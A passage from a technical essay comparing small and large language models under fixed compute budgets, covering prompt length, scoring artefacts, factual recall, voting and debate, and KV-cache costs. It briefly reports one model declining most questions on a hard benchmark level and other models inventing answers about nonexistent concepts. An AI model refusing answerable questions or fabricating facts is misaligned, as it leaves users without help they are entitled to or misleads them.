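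Hakim argues that the brief prompt must have acted on the large models' wordiness, because it helped them so much and barely affected the small ones. Selection can produce the same pattern. Suppose 19 small models have a true accuracy of 70% and four large ones have 80%. On the selected questions, the small models score about 75% and the large ones 53%. A fresh measurement would return both groups to their true accuracy, so the small models would lose 5 points and the large ones would gain 27. Hakim measured a loss of 3.1 and a gain of 26.3. The large models change more because an average over four models varies much more than an average over 19, so the selected questions are mostly ones where the large models did badly by chance. With 10 small and 11 large models, a fresh measurement would instead lower the small models by about 13 points and raise the large ones by about 11, which does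 not resemble Hakim's result.

There is some evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation. Two of the four "large" models in the second experiment, Qwen2.5 32B and DeepSeek 67B, are below Hakim's threshold of 70 billion parameters. If Hakim used that threshold when choosing the questions, these two models didn't affect the choice and should have scored about as well as usual. But Qwen2.5 32B got about 40% of the 115 questions right, and DeepSeek 67B got 8% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. Either the large models share a real weakness, or the large group included models below the stated threshold. Exactly 11 of the listed models have 14 billion parameters or more, which would match the appendix text.

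Hakim also acknowledges choosing these large models partly because they seemed especially prone to overthinking, so the reduction of two thirds is an upper estimate.

An established way to separate real reversals from luck is to train many copies of each model. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, training 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, at each of several sizes. Two copies of the same size gave different predictions on about 8% of questions, although their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. To measure this noise, they split the copies into two groups, each with equal numbers of small and large models, and counted how often one group trailed the other. They treated only the reversals in excess of this baseline as real. The largest BERT was worse than the smallest on at least 1% to 4% of questions,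 depending on the dataset, and these questions had more wrong or debatable reference answers than usual.

### Long replies or answers in the wrong format

The brief prompt changed the requested answer format as well as the length. On multiple-choice questions, the brief and answer-only prompts both asked for a letter, while the ordinary prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer". Hakim's scoring program marked a reply wrong if it found no option letter. A large model that explained the right option in words could therefore fail with the ordinary prompt and succeed with the brief one, even if its reasoning was equally good in both.

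This would explain the results on BoolQ. Its ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", so the brief prompt didn't make the format any clearer. The brief prompt also asked for a reason, which allowed a longer reply. Hakim suggests instead that reading a passage requires elaboration, which is possible, but the prompts differ too much between benchmarks to tell. A prompt that asked for a letter without limiting the length would separate the two explanations, but Hakim did not include one.

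A lack of instruction training may have made the problem worse. Hakim lists DeepSeek 67B and one of the 70B Llama models as base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. The large group has only four models, so one that doesn't answer in the expected form lowers the group's accuracy by 25 points.

GSM8K is a fairer test of brevity because its brief prompt asked for a shorter solution without specifying a format. Even there, scoring could favour short replies. Hakim's program looked for a number after "answer is", "equals" or an equals sign, and a long solution contains many equals signs before the final one. When Verma scored one set of GSM8K replies from Qwen3 8B in several ways, taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.4%. A looser rule that also looked for phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from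 the middle of the working. Hakim checked 200 replies by hand and found that the program had extracted the right answer in 98.5% of them, which suggests it was much more reliable than Verma's looser rule. But an error rate of 1.5% across 46,035 replies would still mean about 690 wrong scores, and choosing questions on which large models failed would tend to select for these errors.

Hakim's 512-token limit on replies probably had little effect on the results. Half of the large models' replies to the 115 questions were shorter than 197 tokens. In Verma's tests, a 512-token limit cut off only 3.0% of Qwen3 8B's replies on GSM8K, while a 256-token limit cut off 59.2%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that Llama 3.3 70B scored about 76% on GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens and 78% with 4,096. Hakim does not report how many replies reached the limit, so the limit may still have affected a few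 questions.

A tight token limit can change which model scores higher. On the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that an 8B Llama model scored 21.2% and the 70B model 13.6% with a limit of 512 tokens. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the smaller model's lead had little practical value. With 4,096 tokens, the 70B model reached 50.0%.

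It is also unclear whether larger models are generally wordier. Hakim suggests that training on human ratings rewards thoroughness and that larger models learn this better. But in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, a 2026 benchmark of unnecessary length, more capable models did not give steadily longer replies to questions that needed only a short answer. Among 57 models, newer ones were only slightly wordier (a correlation of 0.21).

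However, extra words are not necessarily useful. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared models that take both images and text. A model that wrote about 60 tokens per reply without reasoning first was always less accurate, by 2.6 to 54.9 points, than a model trained on different data that wrote about 30. The gap was largest on a task that required marking objects with boxes, where the wordier model again lost points because of its output format, as it mostly failed to write valid boxes.

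Hakim's results still support trying a brief prompt, one that asks for a short answer in a fixed form, before replacing a large model with a small one. Some large models did badly with a bare prompt, and the brief one recovered much of the loss while cutting the length of their replies by 60%. Even with the brief prompt, a 70B model at the average lengths above used about 17 times the FLOPs of a 3B model for writing alone, down from about 37 times with the ordinary prompt. The results do not establish that long replies cause the errors, or that small models are better on 7.7% of questions. Even if small models were better on those questions, a user would need to identify them in advance, and large models led on six times as many.

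### An efficiency score that favours small models

A small model can also come out ahead because the score includes its low cost. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Efficiency Analysis*, compared 16 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on five tasks and concluded that models of 0.5 to 3 billion were the most efficient on all of them. Their Performance-Efficiency Ratio combines accuracy with throughput per chip, memory use and delay:

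$$\text{PER} = \sqrt[4]{A \times T \times M \times L}.$$

Each of the four terms runs from 0 for the worst model in the comparison to 1 for the best. Three of them measure efficiency, so a small model starts with a large advantage. Because the terms are multiplied, the worst model on any one of them scores zero overall. Qwen2.5 72B used the most memory, so it scored zero on every task, even though it had or tied for the highest accuracy on three of the five.

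GSM8K shows how far the ratio can depart from accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | A | T | M | L | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.7% | 0.043 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.0% | 1 | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

The 0.5B model scored six times as high but solved well under half as many problems. Its score also depends on the comparison including Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model that was slightly less accurate on GSM8K, at 35.3%. Without Llama 2 13B, the 0.5B model would have had the lowest accuracy, and its ratio would have fallen from 0.45 to zero.

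Under a fixed inference budget, the goal is the highest accuracy that the budget allows. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 3B got 69.9% right and generated 2,657 tokens per second per chip, compared with 92.0% and 48 tokens for Llama 3.1 70B. A user whose budget allows the slower model gains 22 percentage points by choosing it. The ratio hides this choice because it fixes in advance how much speed makes up for a wrong answer.

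The accuracy figures are more useful than the ratio. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Qwen2.5 0.5B was right 91.7% of the time and the 72B model 88.6%. Here a tiny model matched or beat a large one with a single answer, though the difference is modest for 1,000 reviews, and the 0.5B model had the highest score of all 16, so some of its lead may be chance. On questions about a supplied passage, Qwen2.5 3B scored 72% and the 72B model 80%, a gap of 8 points, compared with 11 on GSM8K. Some other scores probably reflect answer format again. Phi-3.5, with about 4 billion parameters, classified only 48% of the film reviews correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

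### Hidden reasoning before a short answer

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning, which the user may not see, before giving the answer, so the length of the visible reply has little effect on the cost. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) collected 151 results from 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks. In runs with reasoning switched on, hidden tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the total cost, including the cost of reading the prompt, at May 2026 prices. At that share, removing the visible answer entirely would save at most 5.3%. Saving more requires reducing the reasoning, which many models allow through an effort setting.

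To judge whether reasoning is worth its cost, Wani and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy by the increase in tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy with reasoning} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{tokens with reasoning} \,/\, \text{tokens without}}.$$

Accuracy is measured in percentage points, so a gain of 5 points for five times as many tokens gives a score of 1. Treating 1 as the break-even score is a convention, since the value of a percentage point of accuracy depends on the user.

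Reasoning helped most on competition mathematics and also worked well on programming problems. It helped little on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions that mostly test knowledge. Raising GPT-5.2's effort from medium to the highest level added 1.5 points there but, judging by the published scores, took almost six times as many tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, raising DeepSeek V4 Pro from high to maximum effort lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points. The drop amounts to about three questions and could be chance, but the extra tokens did not improve the score.

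Wani and colleagues compared reasoning settings rather than model sizes, but their results also matter for comparing sizes. By the rule of two FLOPs per parameter per token, a 70B model uses as much compute to write a 200-token answer as an 8B model uses to write 1,750 tokens. A small reasoning model can easily exceed that, and some write more tokens than larger models do, so a short question with a one-letter answer may take more compute on the small model.

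## Factual and exam questions without supporting text

Small models did well on questions with retrieved passages because the answer was already in the prompt. Without passages, a model must produce the answer from its parameters. The answers are just as short and take as little compute to resample, but more samples can't supply a fact that the model never stored. Larger models store more facts, and in most of the experiments below they were more accurate even when the small model had as much compute or more.

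### How many facts a model can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2024) estimated this capacity by training models on controlled sets of facts, such as "the capital of the USA is Washington D.C.", and measuring how much they retained. The limit was about 2 bits per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not lower it. At that rate, a 7B model can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

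Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits to store, because there are some 500 plausible years. One founding year therefore takes up between two and five parameters.

A 7B model falls far short of answering almost any question that Wikipedia covers, even though this arithmetic implies it should be able to. A large part of the reason is how often the model sees each fact in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) recounts that models reached 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit with 100 exposures. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that capacity grows in proportion to model size, and that models memorised almost nothing accurately in fewer than about 35 passes over the facts. Most obscure facts appear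 far less often than that in ordinary training text. The 2 bits are therefore an upper limit, and how close a model gets to it depends on the training data.

### Accuracy by model size

Bojie Li (a different author from the Li of the code-completion thesis) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. After removing ambiguous ones, Bojie Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. With $N$ in billions of parameters, the fitted line is roughly

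$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 24 + 15.9\,\log_{10} N,$$

where the 24 follows from the paper's published size estimates. The line gives 32% for a 3B model, 39% for 8B and 54% for 70B. It explains 91% of the variation between models.

The question set somewhat favours large models. The procedure used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into levels, and it dropped about 15% of candidates because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. Keeping those questions would probably give a flatter line.

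Larger models also scored higher on other factual tests. In *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of factual questions in Korean, the score within one model family rose from 3.6 at 0.5 billion parameters to 32.6 at 14 billion. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that SmolLM models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters correctly answered 12.5%, 20.8% and 34.7% of questions on LAMA, an older factual test.

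In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works exist. The table shows the results for three Llama models.

| Llama model | References fully verified | References not found |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 30% | 42% |
| 70B | 63% | 18% |
| 405B | 72% | 13% |

The models could choose which works to list, so even the 30% flatters the 8B model. Its correct references had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B model's. Smaller models fell back on templates. Of nine political science references from a 1B model, eight were the same 1971 book with different years. (Smith co-founded the company whose software checked the references, but the other four authors ran the validation against human judges.)

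Across 16 dense models, Smith and colleagues fitted the quality of the references, from 0 to 1, as

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of publications on the topic. Dividing 1.48 by 0.46 gives 3.2, so making a model ten times as large helps about as much as moving to a topic with $10^{3.2}$, or some 1,600, times as many publications. The fit explains only 60% of the variation, and the ratio is rough, but it shows how costly it is to reach rare facts by adding parameters.

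For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy on Li's questions better than active parameters did, explaining 67% of the variation against 41%. This matters under a FLOPs budget, which counts only active parameters. A model with 700 billion total parameters and 35 billion active would need half as much arithmetic per token as a dense 70B model, yet the fitted line predicts its accuracy would be about 16 points higher. However, it would need more memory to hold all its parameters.

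Li found that factual recall in newer models of the same size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Exam scores at fixed size rose much faster, by 0.8 points a month on MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on GPQA-Diamond. Comparisons between the 2024 Llama models are therefore more likely to remain valid for factual questions than for exam questions.

Longer reasoning doesn't improve recall much either. Across 30 pairs of model settings, Li found that switching on reasoning added 2.3 points on average, but none on the most obscure questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that more computation did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. GPT-5 mini gave more false answers when it reasoned for longer.

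### Accuracy and willingness to abstain

Size has much less influence on whether a model that lacks a fact says so or makes something up than on how many facts it knows. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently give fewer false answers. The 9B Nemotron Nano scored better on the benchmark's combined index than models of similar or larger size. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that don't exist, larger Qwen3 models generally abstained more reliably, up to 14B. But Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B invented answers much more often, in some cases more often than the smallest models in their families.

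Refusals also distort measurements of knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. But on one of the harder levels, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%, so Sonnet 4 may well store as many facts as the older model.

A user's choice of model then depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a small model answers 30% of questions correctly and 10% wrongly and declines the rest, while a large one answers 45% correctly and 50% wrongly. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.4, the small model is more useful despite its lower accuracy. These figures are invented, but real models do differ this much in how often they decline to answer.

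### Drawing again when the fact is missing

Suppose a question has 100 equally plausible answers and the model has stored nothing that favours any of them. Each sample has a 1% chance of being right. Coverage, the chance that at least one of 90 samples is right, is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. But the samples don't indicate which answer is right, so a vote for the most frequent answer is right 1% of the time, the same as a single guess. Fusion with the same model adds no information about which answer is right.

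Resampling can help when the model remembers the answer only faintly. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and each of 90 others 1%, the right answer will appear about nine times in 90 samples, and most of the others once or not at all. Voting then picks the right answer about 95% of the time, up from 10% with one sample. Resampling therefore helps when the right answer is already the model's most probable one, and Wu and colleagues proved the same condition for voting in general.

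How often models have such faint memories decides whether resampling is worth anything here. Yona and colleagues suspect that it isn't often.

### Guessing without reading the question

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) asked how much coverage a method could reach while ignoring the question. Their baseline lists the $k$ most common answers to a dataset's training questions and counts a success if the right answer is on the list. A second method takes a few samples from a model, then fills the remaining attempts from the same list.

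They used 128 MATH problems, with the samples that Brown and colleagues had drawn for their study of repeated sampling. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the results for Llama 3 70B were:

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 1,000 samples from the model | 97% |
| 10 samples, then 990 listed answers | 91% |
| 1,000 listed answers | 73% |

MATH answers are often small whole numbers, so a fixed list of guesses, used without reading the problems, includes the right answer to nearly three quarters of them. Ten samples closed 75% of the gap between that list and 1,000 samples. The other 990 samples added six percentage points, or about eight problems.

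To remove the effect of guessing, Yona and colleagues rescale coverage as

$$\frac{C_{\text{model}} - C_{\text{list}}}{1 - C_{\text{list}}},$$

which is 0 for a model that does no better than the list and 1 for one that covers every question. Llama 3 70B scores 0.89. All the Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters, fell below zero. The authors read ten Pythia 12B solutions that ended in the right answer and found the reasoning wrong in nine. Brown and colleagues had judged most of Llama 3 8B's correct solutions on GSM8K sound, so lucky guessing seems to be mainly a problem with weak models.

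The factual test ran Gemma 2 and Gemini models on 128 items from EntityQuestions, which asks for facts such as a person's place of birth. The list for this test contained common answers to the same type of question. With enough attempts, it covered more questions than the models did, and taking a few model samples before using the list covered the most. Some types of question have few possible answers, so guesses from the list soon include most of them.

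The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a list never repeats itself and independent samples do. In the example with 100 possible answers, 90 different guesses cover 90% and 90 random ones cover 60%, though neither method involves any knowledge. A model that loses to the list at high $k$ may therefore still recall something, but the loss shows that coverage is a poor measure of knowledge when there are few possible answers. Coverage also favours small models in comparisons with equal inference budgets, since they get more attempts and so more lucky hits. Lucky hits may explain some of Llama 3 8B's lead over the 70B model in MATH coverage, but they can't explain its lead on formal proofs, because nobody can list likely proofs in advance.

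### Exam questions with ten options

MMLU-Pro mixes recall with reasoning, and most of its questions offer ten options. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, the May 2026 study whose overall result appeared in the section on mathematics, tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 1,000 of these questions. It gave the models four ways to use extra compute:

- In self-consistency, the model writes several solutions and takes a vote.
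- In self-refinement, it criticises and rewrites its own solution.
- In debate, several copies of the model read one another's answers and revise their own.
- In a mixture of agents, several copies write solutions, later layers combine them, and a last copy writes the final answer.

No 8B configuration reached 53%. The 70B model scored 64.3% with a single step-by-step answer, which used less compute than the largest 8B configurations. The sampling error is about ±3 points, far too small to explain the gap.

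Swapping models within the mixture of agents shows where the weakness lies. These are the scores with five copies and four layers:

| Writers of the solutions | Final answer by 8B | Final answer by 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 51.2% | 52.9% |
| 70B | 69.6% | 71.4% |

A small model can combine a large model's solutions with little loss, but a large model can't make up for the flaws in a small model's solutions. The 70B model did 11 points worse after reading the 8B model's solutions than it did alone. If the 8B model's main problem were choosing among its answers, having a stronger model do the last step should have helped more. The results are consistent with the 8B model lacking knowledge, though weak reasoning in its solutions could also explain them.

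Both models ran with parameters compressed to 4 bits, which may have hurt the 8B model more. Allen-Zhu found that stored knowledge survives rounding to 8 bits, but 4-bit compression is much harsher, so that finding may not apply here. The tests also included only models without built-in reasoning.

*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) tested five other small models on 500 MMLU-Pro questions in October. Each copy of a model had a fixed window of 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, which had to hold everything it read and wrote. The table averages results over the window sizes and, for voting and debate, over group sizes of two to eight.

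| Model | One answer | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.8% | 37.1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.9% | 53.2% | 32.4% |
| Falcon3 7B | 48.6% | 53.4% | 38.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49.0% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.7% | 60.6% | 40.2% |

Debate did badly because reading used up the room for reasoning. If the window is $W$ tokens, the question takes $q$, each message from another copy takes $m$ and fixed instructions take $c$, then a copy in a group of $n$ can write

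$$g = W - q - (n-1)m - c$$

tokens. On MMLU-Pro $q$ averages 258, $m$ is 320 and $c$ is 64. In a window of 1,200 tokens, a model working alone has 878 tokens left for its solution and a member of a group of three has 238. Qwen2.5 7B's solutions typically run to 490.

For Qwen2.5 7B, a single reasoner did better than any debate group at every token budget, however input and output tokens were weighted. Voting still beat the single answer by 5.3 points, because voters don't read one another's output and can use the whole context window for their own work. The debate result also doesn't show that longer reasoning would help the single reasoner. With room for 8,192 tokens, it stopped after about 530 and scored 49.5%.

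Voting added between 2 and 5 points for these models, but none of them reached the 70B model's 64.3%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and samples of questions. Still, voting brought the two 7B models to an average of about 53%, and no 8B configuration in the other study reached that figure. By the formula in the first section, one 490-token answer from a 70B model uses as much of the inference budget as about 13 answers from an 8B model. If voting over those 13 answers added only a few points, most of the gap between the two models would remain.

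### What the evidence in the prompt changes

Small models are much better at extracting an answer from a supplied passage than at recalling it. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested three sizes of nanochat, a small open model, on questions from Natural Questions. Adding a passage that contained the answer multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest size, 2.1 for the middle one and 1.9 for the largest. On *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of obscure factual questions, leading commercial models scored almost perfectly when they could use tools.

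Neither work compares a small model given passages to a much larger one without them on the same budget, but their results allow a rough estimate. Without passages, Li's line puts an 8B model at 39% and a 70B model at 54%, a ratio of 1.4. Even the smallest gain in *NanoKnow* would raise the 8B model above the 70B model.

But the search has to find the answer often enough. Suppose a 3B model is right 70% of the time when the passages contain the answer, roughly its level in Wang and colleagues' retrieval experiment, and 32% of the time otherwise. It would then match the 70B model's 54% if the search found the answer for about 57% of the questions. The true threshold is probably higher, because irrelevant passages can mislead a model that would have answered correctly on its own, as they did in Pandey's tests.

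The longer prompt uses compute too. If the large model has $a$ times as many parameters, the question takes $Q$ tokens and both answers take $D$, the small model with passages is no more expensive as long as the passages are at most

$$(a-1)(Q+D)$$

tokens long. For a question of 30 tokens, the limits against a 70B model are:

| Answer length | 8B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 310 tokens of passages | 890 tokens |
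| 64 tokens | 730 tokens | 2,100 tokens |

The inference budget has room for a few well-chosen paragraphs but not a long document. An 8B model that reads 2,048 tokens of passages and writes a 64-token answer uses about 2.6 times the FLOPs of a 70B model answering from memory. The difference in waiting time is smaller because the 8B model processes the passages in parallel. Additional samples become worth drawing because the passages give the model evidence for the right answer, and each sample adds only the compute needed to generate it.

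The search must also use little compute. Having a 72B model read 100 candidate passages of 100 tokens each takes about 110 times as much compute as having a 70B model write one 64-token answer without passages, so the user would need keyword search or an embedding model instead.

If the budget also covers running the large model on the passages, the user may still gain from it. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 20 open models with retrieval and found that accuracy still rose with total parameters (a rank correlation of 0.60), but the rate of correctly declining to answer had no significant link with size. Training may help small models decline correctly. *Knowledgeless Language Models* trained small models on text with the names removed so that they would rely on supplied evidence rather than memory. When these models answered from a passage, their confidence tracked their accuracy better than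 ordinary models' confidence did, but without a passage the 1.7B version answered only 3.9% of the LAMA questions.

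## Long reasoning on competition problems, with memory traffic counted

Longer reasoning rarely helps a model recall a fact, but it helps a lot on competition mathematics, where many models now write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. At that length, a chip can spend most of its time reading the KV cache from memory, which FLOPs don't measure. Sadhukhan and colleagues argued in June 2025 that earlier studies had overrated small models by counting only FLOPs. When they also counted memory reads, moving to a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters, was usually a better use of the budget than longer reasoning or more attempts.

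### The cost of a long answer

The cost has three parts. Suppose a model with $P$ parameters reads a prompt of $L_{in}$ tokens and writes $N$ answers of $L$ tokens each, and its KV cache holds $D$ numbers per token.

The first part is the arithmetic with the parameters, which takes $2NPL$ FLOPs by the usual rule. This count excludes processing the prompt, which is short on these problems.

The second part is attention. To write a token, the model compares it with every earlier token and combines the numbers stored for them. This takes $2rD$ FLOPs per earlier token, where $r$ is the number of attention heads that share each stored set of numbers (2 to 8 in the Qwen3 family). On average, the whole prompt and half the answer come before each generated token, so the total is $rND(2L_{in}L + L^2)$.

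The third part is reading the stored numbers from memory. At 16-bit precision each number takes two bytes, and the chip has to read them all again for every new token. The $N$ answers can share one reading of the prompt's cache, but each has to read its own text, which makes $D(2L_{in}L + NL^2)$ bytes. To put bytes and FLOPs on one scale, Sadhukhan and colleagues multiply the bytes by $I$, the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. The full cost is

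$$C = 2NPL + rND(2L_{in}L + L^2) + I\,D(2L_{in}L + NL^2).$$

The paper uses NVIDIA's B200 chip as its reference but gives no value for $I$. The B200 performs about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second and reads about $8 \times 10^{12}$ bytes per second, so $I$ is about 280. Reading the cache therefore takes at least 35 times as long as the attention arithmetic.

The chip also has to read the model's weights to generate each token. The formula leaves this out because a busy service generates tokens for many requests at once and reads the weights once for all of them.

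Cache reads affect small models most because their caches are large relative to model size. The table's cache sizes for the 4B and 14B models are derived from figures in *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns use $I = 280$ and exclude the prompt.

| Qwen3 model | Weights | Cache for 32K tokens | Attention and cache cost, as a multiple of parameter cost: 4K-token answer | 32K-token answer |
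|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.2 GB | 3.5 GB | 55 | 440 |
| 4B | 8 GB | 4.5 GB | 11 | 86 |
| 14B | 28 GB | 5 GB | 3.4 | 27 |
| 32B | 64 GB | 8 GB | 2.4 | 19 |

The 32B model has 53 times as many parameters as the 0.6B model but needs only 2.3 times as much cache. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters multiplied the cache by 1.18 in Qwen3, 1.27 in Llama 3 and 1.46 in Qwen2.5.

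In their example, 8,000 tokens from the 14B model take about as much compute as 24,000 tokens from the 4B model when they count only parameter arithmetic, and 24,000 tokens are enough to finish most problems. When they also count cache reads, the same budget allows the 4B model only about 9,000 tokens. The formula gives about 8,900 at $I = 280$, so the value of $I$ assumed here is at least consistent with theirs.

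Cache reading grows with the square of answer length, so one long answer needs more of it than several short ones with the same total number of tokens. Four answers of 8,000 tokens need as much cache reading as one of 16,000. Unusually long answers also raise the average amount of cache reading. If half of a model's answers run to 4,000 tokens and half to 28,000, cache reads are 56% higher than if all of them ran to 16,000.

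### Thresholds of 14B and 7B

Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 30 problems of AIME24, varying the maximum answer length. When they counted only FLOPs, every size was the best choice over some useful range of budgets. When they also counted memory reads, the 0.6B model was best only where accuracy was negligible. Answers longer than 10,000 tokens were worthwhile only for the 14B and 32B models. With the 1.7B or 4B model, switching to a larger model helped more than allowing longer answers, even at lengths below 5,000 tokens.

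In a second test, the models made several attempts at each problem. Attempts were limited to 32,768 tokens and averaged 14,000 to 16,000. By the full cost, extra budget was again better used on a larger model below 14B, and on more attempts from 14B upwards until the gains faded. Choosing by the full cost reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The 14B model was also almost always the best choice on AIME25 and on 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

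The threshold depends on cache design as well as model size. It was 7B for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, which are Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's outputs. The 7B model needs 1.75 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens, compared with 4.5 GB for Qwen3 8B. The distilled 14B model needs 6 GB, about 3.4 times as much as the 7B model for twice the parameters.

These thresholds are rough. The 32B model's 3-point lead over the 14B model on AIME24 amounts to one problem. In the paper's main text, the 14B model is ahead of the 4B model even below 40% accuracy, but in its appendix the two alternate in the lead until accuracy passes 40%. The second test also measured coverage, so a user without the right answers would need a vote or a reward model to get the same benefit.

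The costs are calculated rather than timed on a working service, and the assumption of very large batches could have exaggerated them, though probably not by much. With 160 requests in a batch, each request's share of reading the 32B model's weights is 0.4 GB per token, while the request's own cache averages 4 GB over a 32,000-token answer. In *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression*, Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues (2025) also found that cache reads dominate. For a batch of 256 and lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, they put these reads at over 90% of generation time for the distilled 1.5B model and over 80% for the 7B one.

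### Sparse attention and cache compression

Sparse attention limits how many earlier tokens the model reads for each new one. If the limit is $B$ tokens, attention and cache reads take about $2(r+I)DB$ work per new token, however long the answer gets. The extra work from the large model's additional parameters then matters again. The table compares the 14B and 4B Qwen3 models over a 32,000-token answer, leaving out the work of finding which tokens to read.

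| Earlier tokens read for each new token | Cost of a 14B token relative to a 4B token |
|---|---|
| All | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.5 |
| 128 | 2.5 |
| Parameter arithmetic only | 3.5 |

Sadhukhan and colleagues found that, with sparse attention, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models were again the best choice over a wider range of budgets. Accuracy rose by up to 60 points at low budgets and about 5 points at high ones. These gains come from an idealised method that always finds the most relevant tokens. A practical version groups the cache into blocks, compares the new token with each block's average and reads only the best-matching blocks. It raised accuracy by up to 45 points at low budgets and matched ordinary attention with 8.6 times fewer resources. Both sets of figures are optimistic, because the researchers used the settings that had turned out best for each problem within the budget. A simpler method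 that reads only the most recent tokens worked poorly.

Łańcucki and colleagues also made the cache smaller by training models to mark tokens for deletion, with a delay that gives the model time to absorb their content. About a thousand training steps were enough to shrink the cache to an eighth of its size. Compression lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points on average when the number of generated tokens stayed the same. But with the same amount of cache reading, the compressed models could generate more tokens, and they scored 11.5 points higher on AIME24 on average across the 1.5B, 7B and 32B models.

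On AIME24, the 32B model gained 9.1 points, so the two smaller models must have gained more on average. But on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, larger models gained more. Compression therefore lets models reason at length with fewer resources, but it doesn't always favour small models.

Newer methods need no retraining of this kind. *LongFlow* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 11.8 times the throughput with 80% of the cache removed and little loss of accuracy. Accuracy is still poor when the cache is very small. *ReasonAlloc* (2026) tests a method that divides the cache unevenly among a model's layers and attention heads. The method scored about 49% on AIME24 with room for 1,024 tokens but 20% with room for 256. A simpler method that divides the cache evenly scored 10% at the smaller size.

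### The same formula for a 64-token answer

The correction is much smaller for the short answers in Wang and colleagues' retrieval experiment. Each layer of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B stores 2,048 numbers per token. The 3B model has 28 layers, so its $D$ is 57,344, and the 70B model has 80, so its $D$ is 163,840. At 16-bit precision, the 70B model stores 328 KB per token, which matches the figure *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports for a 70B model.

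Processing a 256-token prompt is no longer negligible, so the cost must include $2PL_{in}$ again. For one 64-token answer, attention and cache reads then add 31% to the 3B model's cost and 4% to the 70B model's. For a 32,000-token chain of reasoning, they multiply the 3B model's cost by 90 and the 70B model's by 12. The next table shows how many 3B answers cost as much as one 70B answer.

| Task | FLOPs for parameters only | With attention and cache reads |
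|---|---|---|
| 64-token answers, one shared reading of the prompt's cache | 113 | 98 |
| 64-token answers, separate readings of the prompt's cache | 113 | 46 |
| 32,000-token reasoning | 23 | 3 |

For short answers, the small model keeps most of its advantage if the software lets all samples share each read of the prompt's cache. Without sharing, it loses more than half of its extra attempts but still gets 46, far more than the ten samples that were enough in the retrieval experiment. Before fusion, ten 3B answers use 14% of the budget for one 70B answer with sharing and 24% without, compared with 12% when only FLOPs are counted. For long reasoning, the small model gets only three attempts instead of 23.

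### One user or one chip

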